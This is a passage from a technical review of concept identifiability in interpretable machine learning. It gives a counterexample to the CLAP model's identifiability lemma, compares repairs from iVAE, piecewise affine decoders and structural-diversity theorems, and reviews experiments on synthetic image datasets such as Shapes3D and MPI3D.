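Turning circles does not preserve the diseased distribution, so a counterexample to Lemma 1 needs a single map that works for both labels. The following one does not come from a published paper, but it takes only a little calculus to check. Dividing the diseased density by the healthy density gives

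p(z|diseased) / p(z|healthy) = (1/6) exp(H), where H = 0.375 z₁² + 0.444 z₂².

The ratio is constant wherever H is constant, and each value of H defines an ellipse. In a thin ring between two neighbouring ellipses, the density of diseased patients is a fixed multiple of the density of healthy patients, so both groups spread around the ring in the same way. A map that moves points around every ring without changing this spread therefore preserves both distributions.

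One such map moves each point around its ellipse until it has passed an eighth of the patients on that ellipse. The map is continuous and one-to-one. A patient with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0 lies on the ellipse H = 1.5 and moves to about (1.30, 1.40). This patient has an unusual heart and average lungs, but both learned variables are well away from zero.

The map can also be described as a flow, with velocity

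(g(H) / p(z|healthy)) × (−0.889 z₂, 0.75 z₁),

where g is a smooth function that sets the speed on each ellipse. Points move slowly where healthy patients are common and quickly where they are rare. A flow leaves a density unchanged if the density times the velocity has zero divergence, meaning that as much probability enters each small region as leaves it. For healthy patients, this product is g(H) × (−0.889 z₂, 0.75 z₁), and its divergence is

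g′(H) × [0.75 z₁ × (−0.889 z₂) + 0.889 z₂ × 0.75 z₁] = 0.

For diseased patients, the product has an extra factor of exp(H)/6. This is also a function of H, so the terms cancel in the same way.

A decoder that first reverses the map and then applies f* produces exactly the right images for each label. The learned variables have the same Gaussian distributions as the true ones, and the model still uses two of them. Every point stays on its ellipse, so the formula for the best classifier is also the same. The full CLAP objective therefore cannot distinguish the true concepts from the mixed ones, although the example satisfies every assumption of Lemma 1, and every assumption of Theorem 1 if the simple classifiers include quadratic ones.

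The claim about prediction still holds. A one-to-one decoder loses no information about the image, and the model requires the learned style features to be independent of both the label and the core features. The core features must therefore contain all the information about the label, whether or not they are mixed.

With two concepts and zero means, this construction requires the variance ratios to be both above 1 or both below 1. If one variance rises and the other falls, the ellipses become open curves, which don't allow circulation. With three or more concepts, the density ratio is constant on surfaces, which allow circulation whether the variances change in the same direction or in opposite directions.

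Taeb and colleagues presented the paper at a 2022 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. No journal version or corrected proof appears to have followed.

### Repairing the theorem

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) attributes the ambiguity in generative models to the distributions that the latent variables may have and the functions that the decoder may compute. Another solution remains possible only if it is compatible with both. More labels restrict the distributions, and a simpler kind of decoder restricts the functions.

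#### More labels

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. CLAP's concept-learning part closely resembles a variation of the iVAE. The iVAE's encoder receives the image and an additional observed variable, such as a class label or a time. The latent variables are independent given this additional variable, and their distributions depend on it.

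Their theorem requires nk + 1 suitably different values of the additional variable, where n is the number of latent variables and k is the number of changing quantities that describe each distribution. A Gaussian has a mean and a variance, so two concepts need 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 label values. If only the variances change, as in the example, three are enough. Taeb and colleagues give the requirement for Gaussians as twice the number of latent variables, which is one too few. They also present needing only two label values themselves as an improvement, but the counterexample shows that it isn't.

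A third label makes a difference because it adds a second density ratio. The ratio between an image's densities under two labels depends only on the data, so every model that fits the data must reproduce it. In the example, the first ratio fixes the value of 0.375 z₁² + 0.444 z₂² for each image but not z₁ and z₂ separately. Suppose patients with another disease have variances of 9 and 4. The ratio between their density and that of healthy patients also fixes 0.444 z₁² + 0.375 z₂², and the two values together determine z₁² and z₂². The eighth-turn map now fails because it moves (2, 0) to (1.30, 1.40), which changes the second quantity from 1.78 to 1.48.

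The additional label has to provide new information. If the third group had variances of 1.6 and 1.8, it would determine only half of 0.375 z₁² + 0.444 z₂², a quantity the first two groups already determine, and so would not rule out the curved map.

The general proof follows the same steps. Khemakhem and colleagues take the log-density of an image under each label, subtract the log-density under a reference label, and solve the resulting linear equations. The subtraction cancels the terms that depend only on the decoder. It would also cancel the terms for CLAP's style features, whose distribution does not depend on the label, so the argument should carry over to the core features. The result still allows a linear mixture of quantities such as z₁² and z₂². If the decoder is smooth enough, further theorems rule out this mixture, leaving only a change of order and a separate transformation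 of each variable. These theorems do not apply when only the means of Gaussian variables change with the label, because a rotation of the variables then fits equally well, however many labels there are.

In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 label values, the iVAE's variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true variables. An ordinary VAE and two variants failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed a proof for discrete observations in the published paper, but they later found an error and withdrew the claim.

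CLAP's experiments often have more label values than its theorem requires. For the synthetic dataset MPI3D, Taeb and colleagues created four yes-or-no labels from an object's colour, shape and size. Their rules allow 11 combinations of answers, while the iVAE theorem would need seven for three Gaussian concepts. Colour and shape are not Gaussian, so neither theorem strictly applies. But when the researchers kept only one of the four labels, which leaves two values, CLAP recovered the concepts less well, as one would expect from the counterexample.

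#### A piecewise affine decoder

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, keep the two Gaussians but restrict the decoder to piecewise affine functions. Such a function divides its inputs into regions and is linear plus a constant within each region. Networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, compute functions of this kind.

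If the true generator and the decoder are both piecewise affine, continuous and one-to-one, then any two models that fit the data differ only by a linear map and a shift. This is the step missing from CLAP's proof, and the rest of the proof can then use the argument about variance ratios. The eighth-turn map is curved, so combining it with a piecewise affine generator gives a decoder that is not piecewise affine and is therefore excluded.

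The theorem does not require observed labels. The mixture distribution in L_p already has uncorrelated core features within each component, so in principle L_p alone would be enough to find the concepts. L_p alone failed in CLAP's experiments, which suggests that the labels help training find a good solution.

CLAP's decoder uses ReLU units, but the process behind real X-rays may not be piecewise affine, and Kivva and colleagues caution that the assumption may be unrealistic. A large ReLU network can also approximate a curved decoder arbitrarily closely. The true concepts would then score only slightly better than the alternatives, and the difference might not be detectable from a finite set of images. In 50 simulations with very small models, the true parameters were always the unique optimum, but Kivva and colleagues could calculate the likelihood exactly in those models. Their theorems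 concern that likelihood, whereas a VAE maximises a lower bound on it.

| Result | Label values for two concepts | Decoder | Concepts recovered up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taeb and colleagues, as stated | 2 | Continuous and one-to-one | Order and scale, but the curved map is a counterexample |
| Khemakhem and colleagues | 5, or 3 if only variances change | Smooth and one-to-one | Order and a separate transformation of each concept |
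| Kivva and colleagues | 2, which may be hidden | Continuous, piecewise affine and one-to-one | Order, scale and shift |

#### Classes that involve different concepts

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) also divides features into those that depend on the class and those that do not, but it drops the Gaussian assumption and relies instead on differences in which concepts each class involves. In the paper's example, sharks and turtles share the concept "ocean", but only turtles have a shell. Comparing the two classes can separate the shell from the shark's concepts, provided the model uses as few links between classes and concepts as possible.

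This would not help in the heart and lung example, where one disease affects both organs, but it could help a hospital with data on one disease that alters only the heart and another that alters only the lungs. With enough such differences, Zheng and colleagues recover every class-dependent concept, up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

### The best classifier is quadratic

Theorem 1 also needs the best possible classifier to be one of CLAP's simple classifiers. In the example, if healthy and diseased patients are equally common, the log-odds of disease are

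0.375 z₁² + 0.444 z₂² − 1.79.

The constant −log 6 comes from the ratio of the two densities. A patient far from average in either direction is more likely to be ill, so the boundary between the two predictions is an ellipse. This classifier is right about 79% of the time.

CLAP uses a linear classifier in all its experiments, but the best straight boundary in the example reaches only about 62% accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression does worse because both groups are symmetric about zero. With unlimited data, it gives each concept a weight of zero and every patient a 50% chance of disease. A doctor reading those weights would conclude that neither the heart nor the lungs matter.

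The conflict extends beyond this example, because no dataset can satisfy all the assumptions of Theorem 1 when CLAP uses linear classifiers. For two Gaussian groups, the log-odds are linear only if the variances are the same in both. But Lemma 1 requires each core feature's variance to differ between at least one pair of labels, so the log-odds for that pair contain squared terms. Using a separate linear classifier for each of several diseases does not resolve the conflict, because the log-odds between any two combinations of diagnoses are still linear. The abstract of the workshop version by Taeb and colleagues nevertheless describes the concepts as "linear predictors".

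A linear classifier can still work well if the disease also shifts the means, and Taeb and colleagues found linear classifiers accurate on all their datasets, though the theorem does not explain this experimental result. A classifier with both a linear and a squared term for each concept would match the theory better. The core features are uncorrelated within each label, so the best classifier has no terms that combine two concepts. Each concept would still contribute separately to the score, but its contribution would follow a curve instead of a straight line.

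### Reading importance from the weights

For each disease, CLAP reports the linear classifier's weights as the global importance of the concepts. To get a concept's local importance for an image, it multiplies the concept's weight by the encoder's average value for that concept in the image. The theorem does not determine the scale of each concept, so the weights of different concepts are not comparable unless the concepts are on a common scale.

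The quadratic classifier has the same problem. Its coefficients of 0.375 and 0.444 make lung shape look slightly more important than heart size. If the model returned z₁/2 instead of z₁, the heart's coefficient would be 1.5 and the order would reverse. The average contributions to the log-odds do not depend on the units. With equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, they are 0.94 for the heart and 2.22 for the lungs.

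Suppose a linear classifier gives heart size a weight of 1.3 and lung shape a weight of 1.0. The usual way to make these weights comparable is to multiply each one by its concept's standard deviation, but the result then depends on which patients the hospital includes.

| Share of patients with the disease | Heart size: weight × standard deviation | Lung shape: weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
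| 10% | 1.48 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 2.06 | 2.24 |

Both hospitals use the same classifier, but the heart ranks first in one and the lungs in the other. A global ranking therefore has to specify the patient population and use a common scale.

Local contributions do not depend on a concept's scale, but they do depend on its zero point, which the theorem also does not determine. If the model adds 1 to every heart-size value, the contribution of heart size rises by that concept's weight for every patient, and the classifier's constant falls by the same amount. Measuring each concept from its average in a stated population removes this ambiguity. Comparing one concept's weights for two diseases is safer because the concept has the same scale in both.

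## Guarantees for other ways of finding concepts

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, proved that a post-hoc method can recover the true factors from a trained network under any of four sets of conditions. Taeb and colleagues' claim that post-hoc methods cannot, "by construction", ensure that their concepts match the true ones is therefore too strong. However, all four sets of conditions require the network to already contain the factors in a simple form, which no post-hoc method can bring about. Newer theorems describe when ordinary training produces such a network. Zheng and colleagues instead train a new model and find concepts by comparing classes.

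### Recovering concepts from a trained encoder

In the setting of Leemann and colleagues, K true factors z generate an image x = g(z), and a trained encoder f turns the image into an embedding e = f(x), a list of K numbers. The encoder can be the feature extractor of an ordinary classifier. The main assumption is

e = Dz,

where D is a K × K matrix that has an inverse. Each number in the embedding is then a weighted sum of the true factors. A discovery method looks for a matrix M whose rows are concept vectors, and it succeeds if the concept scores Me equal z up to order and scale.

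This assumption removes most of the difficulty behind the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because it means the encoder has already undone every nonlinear step between the factors and the pixels, leaving only the linear mixing D.

Two of the four routes use the statistics of the embeddings. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions with uncorrelated scores. It recovers the factors, up to order and sign, if they are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, and if D keeps their directions perpendicular. Leemann and colleagues consider this last condition unlikely in practice. Independent component analysis (ICA) works for any invertible D, but the factors must be fully independent and at most one may be Gaussian. Rotating two independent uniform factors makes them dependent, because an extreme value of one forces the other close to zero. ICA can use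 this dependence to undo the rotation, but independent Gaussian factors of equal variance stay independent when rotated, so ICA cannot recover them.

Real concepts are often dependent, as the wing and head colours of birds are. The other two routes therefore allow any distribution of the factors and use the encoder's gradients. These gradients show how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each pixel. Disjoint mechanism analysis assumes that, in any given image, small changes to different factors affect different pixels. Independent mechanism analysis assumes only that these changes alter the image in perpendicular directions. Both also require the embedding to stay the same under any pixel change that no factor could have caused.

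### A bird with four pixels

Suppose that a bird's wing brightness w sets pixels 1 and 2 of an image and its head brightness h sets pixels 3 and 4, so x = (w, w, h, h). A trained encoder outputs e₁ = 2w + h and e₂ = w + h. To ignore changes that neither factor could cause, it must read each brightness as the average of two pixels, which gives these gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
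|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both numbers respond to the whole bird. Leemann and colleagues solve this case exactly by choosing as many pixels as there are factors, here pixels 1 and 3, and inverting the square matrix of their gradients. The inverse has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 4), so the concept scores are

2e₁ − 2e₂ = 2w and −2e₁ + 4e₂ = 2h.

The first concept now responds only to the wing pixels and the second only to the head pixels. A concept that mixed w and h would respond to all four pixels and overlap with any other concept, so no other solution is disjoint. The calculation doesn't use the distribution of w and h, so it works even if birds with white wings usually have white heads.

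Independent mechanism analysis fails on the same bird because the mixtures w + h and w − h also satisfy its criterion. Their gradients are proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are perpendicular. To exclude such mixtures, the theorem requires two images between which the squared length of each concept's gradient changes by a different ratio. The algebra is the same as for CLAP's variance ratios, with two images in place of two labels. The curved map that invalidates CLAP's proof is excluded here because e = Dz allows only linear maps.

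The method depends on the encoder ignoring impossible changes. Suppose another encoder outputs e₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₃ − x₄) and e₂ = (x₃ + x₄)/2. Every real image in this example has x₃ = x₄, so e₁ is exactly w and e₂ is exactly h, and nothing needs to be separated. But e₁ also has gradients on the head pixels, so the same recipe with pixels 1 and 3 returns 2w − 4h as its first concept. Ordinary classifiers react to changes that no natural factor would cause, which is why faint, specially chosen noise can change their labels. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical images do not strictly satisfy their conditions on the generator either.

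### What a classifier contains and what it uses

None of the four theorems guarantees that the encoder contains the true factors. If training has discarded head brightness, for example, no choice of M can recover it.

These guarantees also don't ensure that the classifier uses the factors its embedding contains. If a final layer scores a species by e₁ − e₂, the score depends only on w, although the discovery method would correctly report both wing and head brightness as concepts. Once M is known, this is easy to check for a linear final layer, because weights a on the embedding correspond to weights aM⁻¹ on the concepts. Here, those weights are 0.5 for the wings and 0 for the head.

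Because M has an inverse, these concepts preserve all the information in the embedding, and their contributions add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant. Methods that keep fewer concepts lose some information. Kůr and colleagues' bound limits the resulting error in the output, whether or not the concepts are meaningful. The bound is rather loose. On ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier, the actual error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier.

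*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves that ordinary classifier training can make the embedding linear in the true factors if each class's factors form a cluster on a sphere, all clusters have the same spread, and enough clusters lie in different directions. Under these conditions, the true log-odds between any two classes are linear in the factors. A network's log-odds are linear in its embedding, so if the network matches the true probabilities, its embedding must be linear in the factors.

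Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, drop the sphere and state how large the embedding has to be. They assume that the true class scores are W\*z, where the matrix W\* has one row per class, and that the usual softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Let n′ be the rank of W\* after subtracting the average row, which is the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the label. If the embedding has at least n′ dimensions, every perfectly trained classifier satisfies

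f(g(z)) = Az + ν(z) and UA = W\*.

Here U holds the weights of the final layer, and ν(z) is a part of the embedding that these weights cancel. The part that affects predictions is therefore linear in the factors, and the classifier's predictions depend on the factors exactly as the true labels do. With fewer than n′ dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, and the assumption e = Dz fails.

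The theorem guarantees little for a classifier with few classes. Subtracting the average row leaves W\* with a rank of at most the number of classes minus one, so for a classifier that separates healthy from diseased patients, only one combination of factors is guaranteed to be in the embedding. If the log-odds of disease are 2h + 0.5l for heart size h and lung shape l, the embedding must contain that sum, but it need not contain h and l separately, and no matrix M can recover both from the sum alone. Guaranteeing K separate factors requires at least K + 1 classes. A classifier of 200 bird species is a much better candidate, provided that its log-odds are linear, unlike those in the heart and lung example used to test CLAP.

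### More concepts than dimensions

Leemann and colleagues require the embedding to have as many dimensions as there are factors. Sparse autoencoders are instead designed to find more concepts than the embedding has dimensions, assuming that each image shows only a few of those concepts.

Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a two-dimensional embedding, and every image shows at most one concept. An embedding of (2, 2) could come from two units of the third concept, or from two units each of the first and second. Only the first explanation uses a single concept, so it must be the right one. If images can show up to k concepts, ensuring that only one explanation is possible requires any 2k concept directions to be linearly independent.

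*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that under this condition, the distribution of the embeddings determines the directions up to order and scale. Zhou and Klindt prove that a perfectly trained classifier preserves the condition if it holds for the way the labels depend on the factors. These results give a theoretical reason to expect that sparse methods can find true concepts. They do not cover the usual sparse autoencoder, which does not enforce the condition on its dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar cite earlier findings that changing only the random seed can make the same autoencoder return very different concepts from the same data.

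### Comparing sharks with turtles

Zheng and colleagues rely on differences in which concepts each class involves, and they do not need a linear embedding. In their example, a shark has the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while a turtle has "ocean" and "shell". Each concept is a continuous score whose distribution depends only on the classes linked to it. Concepts not linked to any class, such as lighting, form a separate group, z_B.

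Let A_i be the set of concepts linked to class i. The pairwise theorem states that, after the learned concepts ẑ have been put in the right order,

∂ẑ_u/∂z_v = 0 whenever u is in A_i but not in A_j, and v is in A_j.

What the model learns about the concepts unique to one class does not depend on any concept of the other class. "Shell" is the turtle's only unique concept, so the model isolates it completely. The learned versions of "predator" and "sleek body" are free of "ocean" and "shell", but they may be mixed with each other. The theorem gives no guarantee for "ocean", which both animals share, so its learned version may contain all four concepts.

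The proof rests on a simple rule: the learned version of one concept can contain another only if the first is linked to every class that the second is linked to. More classes therefore separate more concepts. Adding a snapping turtle, which is a freshwater predator, and a grass carp, which is a sleek freshwater plant-eater, is enough to separate all four:

| Concept | Shark | Turtle | Snapping turtle | Grass carp |
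|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Sleek body | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Ocean | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Shell | | ✓ | ✓ | |

For any two concepts in this table, some class has the first but not the second. Zheng and colleagues state an equivalent condition and call it structural diversity. Under this condition and some technical ones, the global theorem gives

ẑ_i = h_i(z_π(i)) and ẑ_B = h(z_B),

where π is a reordering and all the functions h are invertible. The model recovers each class-dependent concept separately, up to a change of scale that may be curved, and recovers the remaining concepts only as a group.

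The pairwise theorem still applies to the concepts that differ enough between classes, even when other concepts do not. This is an advantage over CLAP's theorem, which requires every core feature to meet its variance condition. If all dog breeds bark and have fur, the model cannot tell these two concepts apart, but it can still isolate a concept that only one breed has. On photographs of faces, Zheng and colleagues' model learned an age variable that changed the skin, the eyes and the shape of the face together.

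One of the technical conditions is more demanding than it looks. Let p, b and s be the scores for "predator", "sleek body" and "shell", and suppose that within each class p and b are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variances. A model could learn s correctly but replace the other two scores with

p̂ = p cos s − b sin s and b̂ = p sin s + b cos s.

For any fixed s this is a rotation, which leaves the distribution of p and b unchanged. The learned scores therefore have the same distribution as the true ones in every class, and the same links to the classes, yet p̂ depends on the shell. The theorem still holds because this example breaks one of its conditions, which concerns how the learned scores of one animal would respond if its class changed. Turning a shark into a turtle would change s and therefore p̂, even though the model has no link between "turtle" and "predator". No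 photograph shows the same animal as both a shark and a turtle, so neither the data nor a preference for few links can show whether a trained model meets this condition, which Zheng and colleagues call mild. The global theorem relies on the same condition.

### The guarantees side by side

The last column shows whether each theorem also covers the predicted label. "At the optimum" means that it does for a classifier trained perfectly on unlimited data.

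| Theorem | Observed | Main assumptions | Recovered | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taeb and colleagues (CLAP) | Images, class labels | Gaussian core features, uncorrelated within each class, with unequal variance ratios | Each concept up to order and scale, as stated; false in general for two labels | At the optimum |
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Images, a label with enough values | Factors independent given the label; smooth, one-to-one generator | Each factor up to order and a separate transformation | No |
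| Kivva and colleagues | Images | Gaussian mixture; piecewise affine, one-to-one generator | Factors up to a linear map and a shift; separate concepts if CLAP's variance condition also holds | No |
| Bortolotti and colleagues | Images, class labels | Concepts visible in the image and sufficient for the label; no shortcuts in the task | Concepts and rule, up to harmless changes | Assumes a perfect fit |
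| Leemann and colleagues, PCA | Embeddings | Uncorrelated factors with unequal variances, in perpendicular directions | Each factor up to order and sign | No |
| Leemann and colleagues, ICA | Embeddings | Embedding linear in independent factors, at most one Gaussian | Each factor up to order and scale | No |
| Leemann and colleagues, disjoint mechanisms | Embeddings, gradients | Embedding linear in the factors; factors affect different pixels; encoder ignores other changes | Each factor up to order and scale | No |
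| Leemann and colleagues, independent mechanisms | Embeddings, gradients | As above, but with perpendicular changes whose strengths vary by different ratios | Each factor up to order and scale | No |
| Reizinger and colleagues | Images, class labels | Classes form equally spread clusters on a sphere | Factors up to a linear map | At the optimum |
| Zhou and Klindt, linear encoder | Images, class labels | Log-odds linear in the factors; large enough embedding | The combinations of factors that affect the label | At the optimum |
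| Squires and Ravikumar, sparse concepts | Embeddings | At most k active concepts; any 2k directions independent | Each concept up to order and scale | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, pairwise | Images, class labels | Few links between classes and concepts; the condition on changes of class | Concepts unique to one class, separated as a group from those of the other | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, global | Images, class labels | As above, with structural diversity | Each class-dependent concept up to order and a separate transformation | No |
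| Kůr and colleagues | Embeddings, trained classifier | Concepts reconstruct the embedding well; final layers do not amplify errors much | No claim about true factors | Close to the original classifier's output |

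## Experiments on images whose true factors are known

The theorems about recovering concepts assume unlimited data and perfect training. To measure how well a trained model recovers concepts in practice, researchers need images whose true factors they know, and they usually generate these images with a program. If the program draws an object with a chosen colour, size and position, researchers can check whether a learned variable follows only size. The program can also set the rule that determines the label. The dataset in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) has 16 invented concepts, of which 12 appear in the rules and four appear in the images but don't affect the class.

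Such checks are rarely possible with photographs. In natural datasets, researchers seldom know which visual features cause a prediction and which are merely correlated with it (*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, 2026). For example, an outline of the bird in a photograph may not be the correct heatmap, because the classifier may also use the background.

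Knowing the factors that produced a synthetic image does not reveal which of them a classifier uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the outline of the shape as the correct heatmap. It justifies this by the classifiers' accuracy of around 99%, which suggests that they relied on the shapes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly warns that, for synthetic tabular data, a "correct" explanation defined without reference to the model may not match the model's behaviour. Synthetic images do allow a more direct test of which factors a classifier uses, because the program that generates them can redraw an image with one factor changed.

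Synthetic scenes also lack the visual richness of photographs, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes. A program varies a few factors, often in every combination, whereas nobody can list all the factors behind a photograph of a bird. Success on synthetic images is therefore weak evidence of success on photographs. A method can also do worse on synthetic images than on photographs. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a pretrained vision-language model labelled the bird photographs in CUB well but made several mistakes on the plain geometric scenes of the Shapes3D dataset.

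### CLAP on three datasets

Taeb and colleagues tested CLAP on MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB. The first two show simple objects in different colours, shapes and sizes. SmallNORB consists of black-and-white photographs of toys under controlled lighting and camera angles, although the researchers call all three datasets synthetic. They chose some factors as the concepts to be discovered, and they calculated three or four yes-or-no labels from those factors.

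| Dataset | Factors used for the labels | Other factors | One of the rules for a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Object colour, shape and size | Background colour, camera height and two camera axes | The object is a cone or a pyramid |
| Shapes3D | Object hue and size | Floor and wall hue, orientation, object shape | Size is at most 5 and hue at least 3, each on a scale from 0 to 9 |
| SmallNORB | Object type and lighting | Camera elevation and direction | Lighting is below 3, on a scale from 0 to 5 |

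CLAP's accuracy was above 0.99 on all three datasets. Each predictive variable appeared to change one of the chosen factors in the latent traversals, and the remaining variables had negligible weights in the classifier. Taeb and colleagues identified the factors by looking at the traversals and gave no numerical score of distinctness, although they had the true factors needed to calculate one.

A common measure is the DCI disentanglement score. To calculate it, researchers predict each true factor from the learned variables and measure how much each variable contributes to each prediction. A variable scores 1 if it helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it contributes equally to all of them. With six factors, a variable that contributes equally to two of them scores 1 − log 2 / log 6, or about 0.61, so a middling score can still reflect a lot of mixing. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*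 (2025) reports a score of about 0.80 on Shapes3D for a method that uses no labels. There is no corresponding figure for CLAP.

High accuracy does not fill this gap. On SmallNORB, all three labels depend only on whether the object type is numbered 5 or above and whether the lighting is 3 or above. A model could therefore predict them perfectly without distinguishing the object types within either group.

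CLAP's accuracy on Shapes3D is hard to reconcile with the claim that it recovers factors up to order and scale. Under the rule in the table, the objects with (size, hue) values of (0, 1) and (6, 9) are both "no", but (3, 5), halfway between them, is "yes". A linear score at the halfway point is the average of the scores at the two ends, so it cannot be positive if both are negative. A linear classifier on size and hue can get this label right for at most 88 of the 100 combinations. CLAP's classifier is linear, so either its concepts are curved transformations of size and hue, or it uses more than two variables. The traversals would not easily reveal a curved transformation, because the object would still grow from left to right, only less evenly.

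### Self-explaining networks and the characteristic-capturing VAE

Taeb and colleagues compared CLAP with two other inherently interpretable models. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) uses an autoencoder to learn concepts h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, and a second network to choose their weights for each image:

score(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + …

The contributions add up to the score, as in a linear classifier, so they give each concept's local importance. But the weights θ change from image to image, so no single set of weights gives global importance.

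SENN illustrates each concept with prototypes, here the training images that best represent it. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the prototypes for one concept differed in colour, shape and camera angle. Taeb and colleagues concluded that SENN had failed to find the true factors and had mixed them with irrelevant ones. The prototypes do not prove this, because the prototypes of a variable that measured size perfectly would all be large objects, but could have any colour and camera angle. They do show that a person would struggle to name the concept. Comparing traversals of both models would have been fairer, and was possible because the researchers had given SENN the same decoder as CLAP.

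The characteristic-capturing VAE (CCVAE) gives each label its own latent variables and uses the remaining ones to describe the rest of the image. A label's variables are meant to capture how it appears in the image, such as the kind of smile for the label "smiling". On Shapes3D, the learned variables did not match the true factors, though the evidence is again a set of traversals without a score. The likely reason is that most of the labels there depend on both size and hue, so a variable that captures one of them would tend to change both.

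### Removing parts of CLAP

The experiments that removed parts of CLAP all used MPI3D. Without the sparsity penalty, the predictive variables had little effect on the image, so a person could learn little from their traversals. The model trained only on the prediction objective mixed the factors but still predicted the labels fully.

In the single-label experiment, a "yes" meant that the object was small, was white, green, brown or olive, and was a cone, cube, cylinder or sphere. A "no" did not show whether colour, shape or size was responsible, which may explain why CLAP recovered the concepts less well.

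The evidence for each of these versions is one figure of traversals. Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed can matter more than the method in other VAEs, so scores from repeated runs would have made the comparison much stronger.

### Finding concepts after training

Leemann and colleagues reported scores from more than 300 embedding spaces. They first checked their theorems on two artificial datasets. In FourBars, three bars change brightness and a fourth moves up and down, so each factor affects different pixels, but the factors' effects are always equally strong. Disjoint mechanism analysis recovered the factors perfectly, while independent mechanism analysis failed. In ColorBar, a single bar changes colour, width and position, and the results were reversed. Both outcomes match the theory. However, the researchers had built encoders that met the theorems' assumptions exactly,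 and had only mixed their outputs with a random matrix.

They then trained four kinds of VAE on Shapes3D, after resampling the images so that two of the six factors were correlated. With both factors scaled from 0 to 1, their difference followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The table gives the average DCI score over five runs, first for each VAE's own variables and then for the concepts that disjoint mechanism analysis found in the same embedding.

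| Encoder | Floor and background colour correlated | Orientation and background colour correlated | Orientation and size correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.49 → 0.63 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.56 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.75 |
| DipVAE | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The "up to 29%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain in the first cell. The average gain over all 12 cells is about 9%, one cell shows a 22% loss, and some gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Still, the method improved on the VAE's own variables in 11 of 12 cases and usually beat PCA and ICA, although Shapes3D only roughly meets the method's assumptions. Leemann and colleagues explain that a perfect score is usually impossible because the VAEs encode some factors nonlinearly.

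An experiment with an ordinary image classifier is closer to the normal use of post-hoc methods. The researchers trained a network with a six-dimensional embedding to sort Shapes3D images into eight classes, which depended on object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. When the factors were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.65 and disjoint mechanism analysis only 0.37. When floor and wall colour were strongly correlated, ICA's score fell to 0.31, while disjoint mechanism analysis scored 0.39 and PCA 0.37.

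The best method therefore depends on whether the factors are correlated, which users of a real classifier may not know. A score of 0.39 is also low, about what a variable would get if it contributed equally to three of the six factors. The embedding may be part of the problem, since classification did not require retaining the object's size.

### Accurate models with the wrong concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether trained models learn reasoning shortcuts, which give the right labels from the wrong concepts. They used three tasks: adding two handwritten digits, which has no shortcuts; deciding whether the sum is odd or even, which has many; and sorting images of two to four objects from the Clevr dataset into three classes according to a logical rule. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. DeepProbLog, unlike the other two models, received the correct rule in advance.

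| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: concepts | Clevr: labels | Clevr: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM without concept labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | – | – |
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

The concept bottleneck model learned the digits almost perfectly when the task required them and almost none of them otherwise. A user could barely have detected this difference from its label scores. Having the correct rule helped DeepProbLog on the odd-or-even task, but its concepts were still mostly wrong.

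When the researchers excluded every pair with an even digit followed by an odd digit from training, the concept bottleneck model's label score on those pairs fell from 0.99 to 0.01. The model classified almost every odd sum as even, as the subtraction shortcut would. Labelling all the concepts raised the score to 0.40, and teaching only the rule left it at 0.01. Doing both raised it to 0.97, though the learned rule still scored only 0.69 when tested on the true concepts.

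Bortolotti and colleagues also tried three remedies that need no extra labels:

- Reconstruction requires the model to rebuild the image from its concepts.
- Entropy maximisation encourages it to use all concept values equally often.
- Contrastive learning trains it to give altered copies of an image the same concepts.

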